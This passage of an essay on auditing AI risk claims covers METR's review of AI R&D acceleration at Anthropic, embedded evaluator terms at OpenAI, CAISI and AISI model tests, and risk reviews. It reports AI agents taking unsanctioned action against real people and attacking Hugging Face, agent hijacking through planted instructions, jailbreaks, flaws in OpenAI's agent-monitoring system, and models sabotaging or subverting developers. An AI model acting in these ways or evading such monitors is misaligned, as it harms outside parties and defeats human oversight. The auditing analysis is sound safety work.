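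When no safeguard covers the whole range and no test can settle the dispute in time, a developer can offer at most a provisional conclusion. As with a provisional trade measure under Article 5.7, the developer should say what information is missing and how it will look for it. It should also say what it will do in the meantime, such as giving access only to vetted laboratories, and set a date or event that ends the arrangement. A new model should always end it, because the experts gave their opinions about the old one.

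## When the auditor cannot see or publish the evidence

An auditor who asks for each virologist's estimate may get only a summary, and then has to trust the developer. If the developer instead shares everything on condition that the auditor keeps it secret, the auditor knows enough, but readers have to trust the auditor. Better access lets the auditor rely less on the developer, but it can make readers rely more on the auditor, because more of what the auditor finds is confidential. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how much an auditor takes on trust from the company, but not how much readers have to take on trust from the auditor.

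### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI greatly accelerates the development of its successors, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly. Anthropic gave METR measurements from training runs, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and staff interviews. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

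The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times, and they still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence. The index may overstate the change, because it favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify and because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

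Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but calls that figure very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

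METR therefore did not simply repeat what the company's staff believed, but readers can see much less of the evidence than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

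The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see the benchmark trend, including scores for unreleased models under codenames. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (cited earlier as thezvi) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. But readers can't check what is driving the acceleration or whether anything will soon stop it, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

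METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this forecast, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor whose opinion keeps changing as it sees more should expect that unseen evidence could change that opinion again. Readers can hardly check the forecast themselves.

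### Anthropic's reason, and the objection to it

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publicly explaining what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show others how to speed up too, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

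The safety argument is serious. If the acceleration comes from a particular way of using AI in research, a detailed description might help a less careful developer copy it. But Anthropic would have commercial reasons to withhold the same details even if publishing them were harmless, because it has competitors and was about to offer its shares to the public. Someone who can't see the material can't tell how much of it is dangerous and how much is only commercially valuable. METR could tell, so it would help if an auditor in that position had the right to say which redactions it considers justified.

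Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a broader case for openness in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. The science of losing control of AI is young, there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An accountant can keep a client's ledgers private partly because readers know roughly how accountants check them, but METR's readers have no settled method to rely on. METR's own staff drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

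Some of what Cotra wants could be done without raising McCandlish's worry. METR could publish each team member's estimate of the acceleration, which would show the range of opinion without telling competitors how to achieve it. A second auditor, under the same duty of secrecy, could read the unredacted report and say whether it would have reached the same conclusions. Readers would then no longer depend on one team's judgment, though they still couldn't see the evidence themselves.

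### Who decides what the auditor may publish

No company could veto METR's study of four companies in May. But Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

A pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 is one example of such control. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI, but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out in October. OpenAI says it has fixed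 every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Summarizing most of that material was probably right, because a detailed account of a monitoring flaw would help anyone trying to evade the monitor. But that doesn't justify the pilot's ban on evaluators independently disclosing OpenAI's redactions. Disclosing that OpenAI had removed a passage relevant to one of the conclusions would give an attacker almost no help. Without that disclosure, a reader may assume the summary covers everything important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

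Anthropic offered better terms in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. NDTV reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

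METR's acceleration report and its companion review of Anthropic's August risk report came out three weeks later under the broader right to redact anything non-public. McCandlish says the acceleration work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, which probably explains why the terms differed. The October terms also don't cover SecureBio, which has narrower access and still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

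Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, which banks don't do, and negotiate with each one over what it may see and publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

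- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) to date, and has preliminarily agreed to another test of its monitoring.
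- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is supplementation rather than an audit.

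The publication terms for three of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI before November, and for two of the new ones, compare as follows:

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out | What the auditor may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | Nothing about specific redactions on its own initiative |
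| METR at Anthropic, acceleration report | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depend on them |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team from October | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Also whether the redactions were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
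| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, because a model can do harm inside a company before its release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take concerns there directly. So someone other than OpenAI's executives will learn of a serious problem, although the public may not.

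Transluce says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI chooses which internal evaluations it can review, and decides on each request for more. Who makes that choice can matter more than how much the auditor sees. Suppose a developer has run 100 safety evaluations, of which five went badly, and shows the auditor 80. If the auditor picks the 80 at random, the chance of missing all five bad ones is

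(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. If the developer picks them, all five may be among the 20 it holds back, and 80 good results prove little. An auditor who can't see everything should therefore ask for a full list of what exists and choose from it. Failing that, it can do what Transluce plans to do, and publish what it requested, what the developer refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

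### When the developer has to attest

Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An attestation is a formal statement by the party under review that a fact is true, which the auditor may then cite.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week while staff were using a new model. Apollo can check the monitor's records for the gap. If it finds the gap, it has its own evidence and doesn't need the engineer's remark. If it can't get the records, it can ask OpenAI to attest to the outage and, if OpenAI agrees, report that OpenAI attested to it.

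If OpenAI declines to attest to what the engineer said, Apollo can't report it, but it can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. One claim Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, so it might write: "We asked OpenAI to attest to a fact about its monitoring, and it declined. We therefore give no opinion on whether models attempted subversion during internal use."

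The rule has some merit because an engineer may be wrong or out of date, and a request for attestation makes the company check the fact and take responsibility for it. But attestation adds no outside check, so the auditor is still relying on the developer's word. Under the American audit rules mentioned earlier, staff answers alone are not enough to prove that a control works. The auditor should label these facts as attested and keep them separate from facts it has verified.

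A developer could also attest only to what suits it. If Apollo requested attestations to six reassuring claims and four worrying ones, and OpenAI attested only to the six, every sentence in Apollo's report could be true and the overall picture still too favourable. Apollo can correct for this by reporting how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI declined, and which conclusions each refusal affects. A single refusal proves little, since the claim may be false, confidential or hard to confirm in time. The auditor should ask for a reason and set a deadline, after which it treats a missing reply as a refusal.

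### Staff the auditor may not talk to

Attestation only helps with facts the auditor has heard about. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. She thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

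The gap in Anthropic's classifiers supports her, because someone who worked on the contractors' platforms might have mentioned those platforms in passing to an auditor who didn't know they mattered. Managers who don't see a platform as a risk probably won't put its staff on a list of people for the auditor to meet. And an employee who thinks management is hiding a problem is unlikely to want management to arrange the conversation.

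Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor and often approves the members of their teams. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less expansive than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have.

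OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can follow a process to get statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees it falls short of Altman's promise.

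CNA reports that AI companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. That is a good reason to vet evaluators, as OpenAI does by reviewing and approving Transluce's embedded staff before they start, but a weaker reason to supervise whom approved staff talk to. OpenAI could keep particular subjects off limits, as Anthropic does with model architecture, and let any employee discuss the rest.

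### Writing an opinion around a gap

An auditor with incomplete evidence should begin by listing what it didn't see, including material it received but couldn't read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and another researcher spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. They rightly disclosed this in their report.

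The auditor then works out which conclusions depend on each missing item. A useful test is to suppose that the item would have been as unfavourable as it plausibly could be, and ask whether the conclusion would survive. If it would, the gap needs only a mention. Otherwise the auditor has to narrow its opinion to what the remaining evidence supports, or give no opinion on that point. In the virology case, this might look as follows:

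| What the auditor could not see | What depends on it | What the auditor can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six virologists' individual answers | Whether the panel agreed | Four judged that an amateur would fail; the other two answers are unknown |
| Records from the contractors' platform | Whether the filter covers every route to the model | The filter worked on the public website |
| Any of the conversations the panel read | Whether the panel's estimate has a sound basis | No opinion on the estimate |
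| The names of the filter's suppliers | Nothing in the risk argument | The full conclusion, with a note of the omission |

If the auditor can confirm only that the filter worked on the website, it shouldn't endorse the developer's overall rating of "low", which also depends on the filter working everywhere else. Even if the report carefully limits each finding, a general endorsement at the end would mislead anyone who reads only the last page about how much the auditor confirmed.

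The auditor should also give readers a similar list of redactions. For each one that matters, it should state the kind of evidence removed, the conclusion that depends on it, and the developer's reason for removing it. Where it can do so without revealing the content, the auditor should also say whether the missing evidence makes the risk look larger or smaller than the published evidence does. Readers can then form a view from what they can see and compare it with the auditor's, and the difference is roughly what they are taking on trust.

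A developer might redact only the worrying evidence and forbid the auditor to mention the redactions. The auditor would then do better to publish no conclusion than to sign a misleading report. Before starting work, it should secure a contractual right to withdraw and to announce that it has done so.

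## When the assessment comes from a government

An auditor can insist on terms before reviewing a developer, but governments seldom offer any. A government chooses what to publish, classifies the rest, and doesn't have to answer an auditor's questions. Auditors still have to decide how much to rely on its assessments.

In the most common case, a government institute has tested a model and the auditor wants to use the result as evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both run such tests.

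An auditor may also have to interpret a regulator's decision. In 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. An auditor who cited the block as an official finding of danger would mostly be reporting who won that struggle. It is better to look for the tests behind a decision and, if they are unavailable, to report only that the decision was made.

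Finally, an international body can audit the state itself, checking whether it has the laws, staff and powers to oversee its developers. Nobody does this for AI yet, but such audits have existed in aviation since 1999.

### Reasons to defer more, and reasons to defer less

A government has a public mandate that developers lack, which entitles it to make choices but doesn't make its measurements more accurate. It also earns nothing from selling the model, and it may have secret intelligence. Anthropic's estimate of how likely a capable group is to attempt a biological weapon is a guess about other people's intentions, which an intelligence agency may know more about than any virologist.

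However, governments want their own industries to win, and they can pressure their scientists. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned in July. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. (The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Critics fear that politicians will alter or mute the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. None of this shows that anyone has changed a result.

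Government testers depend on developers for access, much as METR does. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI tests unreleased American models under voluntary agreements, some of which the parties have renegotiated. But CAISI needs no permission to test Chinese models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can download them. So a report about a Chinese model is the easiest for CAISI to publish, both politically and practically.

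CAISI's recent record fits that pattern. In June 2026, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI continue. CAISI nevertheless released assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. Both assessments may be accurate, but an auditor comparing countries from published reports alone would see the faults of Chinese models and few of the faults of American ones.

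### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get round safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

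Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, replied that CAISI's report contained no evidence of malicious code, hidden backdoors or stolen data. Hartford makes open models, so he has a stake too, but he has identified a gap between Lutnick's conclusion and the evidence. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents did send out users' passwords, but on an attacker's instructions. That weakness in DeepSeek's defences is a reason for a business to be careful with it, but it isn't evidence about foreign AI in general, just as studies of hormones did not settle the risk from hormone residues in meat. CAISI's later findings vary between Chinese models. NIST (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 appears potentially more robust against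 hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it has evaluated.

Another complaint was that CAISI had left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* noted. This complaint is weaker, because DeepSeek had released V3.2 only the day before. An auditor should still state the date of the finding.

The propaganda result shows why an auditor should ask for the rates behind a ratio. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated Chinese talking points in about 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers to politically sensitive questions, against 2–3% for American models. An English-speaking user would therefore see them about twice as often as with an American model, but in about one answer in 20. Politicians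 also chose what to test, since the administration used its AI Action Plan to direct CAISI to look for Chinese talking points and gave it no matching task for American ones.

CAISI's next DeepSeek report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), gives more reason for confidence. It put the new model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result its political superiors can't have wanted. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek more expensive. An assessor that sometimes publishes findings against its sponsor's interest deserves more trust when its findings support that interest.

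How far the eight months can be trusted depends on which benchmarks one looks at. CAISI estimates each model's ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 has 800, so the odds differ by a factor of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On three mathematics contests, though, the two models are within three percentage points of each other. Most of the gap comes from two private benchmarks and a hacking benchmark that CAISI built itself. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. One innocent explanation is that models may have seen the public questions in training and that the easier tests are saturated. An auditor can't confirm this without seeing PortBench, but can recalculate the lag without the private tests and report both figures.

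### A British test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested an American model in April 2026 and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest test the model completed was taking over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

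Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But AISI was asking whether the model could do this at all, and one success is enough to show that. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI added that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An auditor applying reasonableness review would have little to add, since AISI claimed no more than its evidence supports.

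AISI also reported that the model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI rightly warned readers not to infer that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, and that AISI later reported that the stronger one completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. An auditor who cites either result has to say which version AISI tested.

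Epoch AI, an outside research group, also checked these claims. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found the stronger version roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known weaknesses, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding weaknesses. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI's check is only partly independent of AISI's because it read some scores off AISI's published charts, so treating the two as separate confirmations would count some of the evidence twice.

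Britain has less at stake in the race between American and Chinese developers, but it still has interests of its own. It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in 2025, and AISI needs developers' goodwill to test models before release. Comparing how an institute describes different countries' models can reveal favouritism. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the assessors described the model as capable of attacking small, weakly defended systems, almost word for word what AISI had said about Mythos Preview. They also reported that the leading American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. They applied the same standard to both countries' models, and the American ones came out as more dangerous.

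| Claim | What an outsider could check | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak and hijack (CAISI, 2025) | Download the models and repeat the attacks, also on newer versions | Scores on private benchmarks |
| DeepSeek V4 is eight months behind (CAISI, 2026) | Rerun the public benchmarks and recalculate the lag without the private ones | PortBench, and that CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance |
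| Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network (AISI, 2026) | Read AISI's paper on the simulation, see whether the conclusion follows, and compare tests by others with access | The ten runs themselves |

Auditors need to check a government body's competence as well as its motives. AISI has disclosed that during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its estimates can also go out of date within months. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports. The next models exceeded the revised trend too.

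### Where the estimate and the acceptable level blur

As in the WTO dispute over Australia's restrictions on apple imports, an auditor can review a government's estimate of a risk but not how much risk the government accepts. AI rules often combine the two in one number, which makes this distinction hard to apply.

Suppose a government will tolerate a 1% chance a year that someone uses a particular model to black out a city. Its analysts estimate that a model poses this much risk when it can complete 25 steps of a simulated attack, so the government sets its threshold for extra safeguards at 25 steps. If an auditor finds good evidence that the risk at 25 steps is closer to 4%, the auditor can report that the threshold allows about four times the risk the government says it accepts, without judging whether 1% is the right limit.

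If the state publishes only the threshold, a reader can't tell whether it chose 25 steps because it thinks attackers are incompetent or because it is willing to tolerate blackouts. An auditor can review the first reason but not the second. All the auditor can do is ask the state to report its estimate of attackers' skill separately from its tolerance for blackouts.

Thresholds in computing power have the same defect, because they combine an estimate of risk with a policy decision. When Illinois limited its audit duty to developers of models above such a threshold, its legislators relied on an estimate that smaller models are less dangerous and also decided how many developers to burden. If a smaller model turns out to be dangerous, an auditor can report that the estimate is out of date, but the legislators should decide whether to burden more developers.

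President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), makes the separation even harder. It directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models may then give the government up to 30 days' early access. If the NSA calls a model "not covered", outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model scored low or the director set a high threshold. In either case, the label means only that the government didn't ask for early access. A developer who presented it as an official finding of safety would be misusing it.

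### Reviewing a claim that rests on secrets

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in August 2026 the White House went over a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. A columnist at Semafor defended the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to warn the government early about new means of cyberattack and defence, which any government would keep to itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asked how the public would know that approved models can be controlled, and whether a developer that won approval with a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage.

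A WTO panel faced a more extreme version of this problem in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2016 Russia restricted the passage of Ukrainian goods through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia invoked a clause that lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". Russia argued that only it could judge whether the clause applied, so the panel had no right to review the matter. The United States, which was not a party to the case, took much the same position.

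The panel disagreed, and divided the clause into parts that it reviewed at different depths:

1. Whether there was an emergency is an objective fact, so the panel decided this for itself. Russia would say little about it, but the panel could rely on public evidence, including a UN General Assembly resolution that referred to armed conflict and the sanctions other countries had imposed on Russia.
2. Which security interests are essential is mainly for the state to say, but it has to say so in good faith and specifically enough for others to see that the claim is genuine. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
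3. The measures must be at least plausible as a way of protecting those interests. Restricting traffic from Ukraine during a conflict with Ukraine passed easily.
4. Whether the measures were necessary was for Russia alone to judge.

Russia won, but a state can fail this test. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States appealed to the defunct Appellate Body, so those rulings never took effect.

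An auditor can review a claim of secrecy the same way. The government says which interest it is protecting, and the auditor asks whether withholding a particular item could plausibly protect that interest. Withholding a working attack method passes this check. Withholding the exact test questions might too, since a developer could train a model on them. It is much harder to see how an enemy would benefit from knowing when the government tested a model, which version it tested, or who approved the threshold. The White House framework is a mixed case, because it is still secret from the public and foreign governments, but the companies whose models it covers have now read it.

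The analogy is limited because Russia needed the panel to accept only that it was entitled to act, and a plausible reason was enough for that. A government that wants an auditor to accept that a model is safe is asserting a fact. Even a good reason for withholding the evidence doesn't show that the model is safe, so the auditor should label the claim as the government's word, like a developer's attestation. A reviewer with a security clearance could do better by reading the withheld material and reporting whether it supports the published conclusion.

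### How aviation audits states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited its member states' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors assess whether a state can properly certify airlines and aircraft; ICAO does not certify them itself. The auditors examine eight elements: basic aviation law, detailed regulations, a working authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems.

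The auditors work through several hundred standard questions, examine files, interview officials, and may visit airlines to check that government inspectors do the work shown in their records. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so a state that passes 640 out of 800 scores 80%. Because every question counts equally, the score can hide a serious weakness, such as having hardly any inspectors despite excellent laws. The state then has to submit a plan for correcting the problems the auditors found.

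ICAO also has a separate category for immediate dangers, called "significant safety concerns." It tells all members about these concerns and publishes those that the state fails to resolve. ICAO can't ground airlines, but other states can act. In June 2015, it raised such a concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. The United States downgraded Thailand that December, which stopped Thai airlines from starting new routes there. Thailand recertified its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

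This method largely spares auditors from deciding how much risk is acceptable. ICAO's standards set a minimum, and each state must define its own acceptable level of safety performance. The auditors ask whether the state has the means to reach it. But an audit of the system can miss a bad decision within it. ICAO's questions could have shown whether the American regulator had a procedure for supervising Boeing's own engineers, though they wouldn't have uncovered the fault in the 737 MAX's software, which relied on a single sensor.

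### Certifying jurisdictions for AI

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something similar for AI, modelled partly on ICAO, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international AI organisation would set standards for regulating civilian AI and certify the jurisdictions that met them, leaving each state to license and inspect its own developers. To enforce certification, member states would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them.

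The proposal appeals to governments because foreign inspectors would examine their regulators rather than their companies' models. Two differences from aviation make it harder to carry out. Aviation had decades of agreed standards before anyone audited states against them, whereas AI experts agree on little that is specific enough to audit. A country can also refuse to let an airline land, but users anywhere can download an open model's weights. The import ban would therefore cover products and services sold across borders but do little to restrict the model itself.

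Governments have since built institutions to exchange information, but none that certifies a jurisdiction. Several government institutes formed an international network in 2024. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice in evaluation. In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but gave neither any power to inspect. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that China is promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which President Xi promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

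The United States has moved away from the kind of oversight that an international body could certify. Trump's order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing of AI models. The most similar US proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license the organisations that audit developers. Transformer reports that a dispute over how far the bill would override state laws has left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

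An auditor can still ask ICAO's questions without a treaty. Before relying on a government institute, it can check public sources to see whether the institute has legal powers, qualified staff, and a way to get problems fixed. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington, but no law requires developers to give CAISI access or act on its findings. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, which also has no regulatory powers. An auditor can therefore give real weight to what either institute measured, but shouldn't assume that a developer fixed a problem because a government found it.

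## Reaching and wording a conclusion: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An auditor who has checked the facts, questioned the experts and listed what it couldn't see still has to say whether the developer's conclusion holds. METR has done this five times for Anthropic's risk reports, between October 2025 and November 2026. It seems to have agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, but it did not always accept the rest of Anthropic's assessment. In May 2026 METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. In November it accepted that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic said they had not reached.

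### How METR grades a claim

METR splits a risk report into its main claims and asks up to three questions about each. The first, adequacy of information, is whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities that a little more disclosure would remove. The second, analytical rigour, is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence. The third, agreement, is whether METR itself believes the claim, based on evidence from the report or anywhere else.

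METR then grades its objections. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its first three reviews.

In the virology case, a developer that didn't say how many conversations the six virologists had read would fall short on information. A developer that inferred from the virologists' opinion that the filter works would fall short on rigour, because the virologists never tested it. An auditor that had tested the filter itself might still agree that the risk is low. A badly argued claim can be true, so it makes sense to record agreement separately.

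### Two reviews of sabotage risk

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

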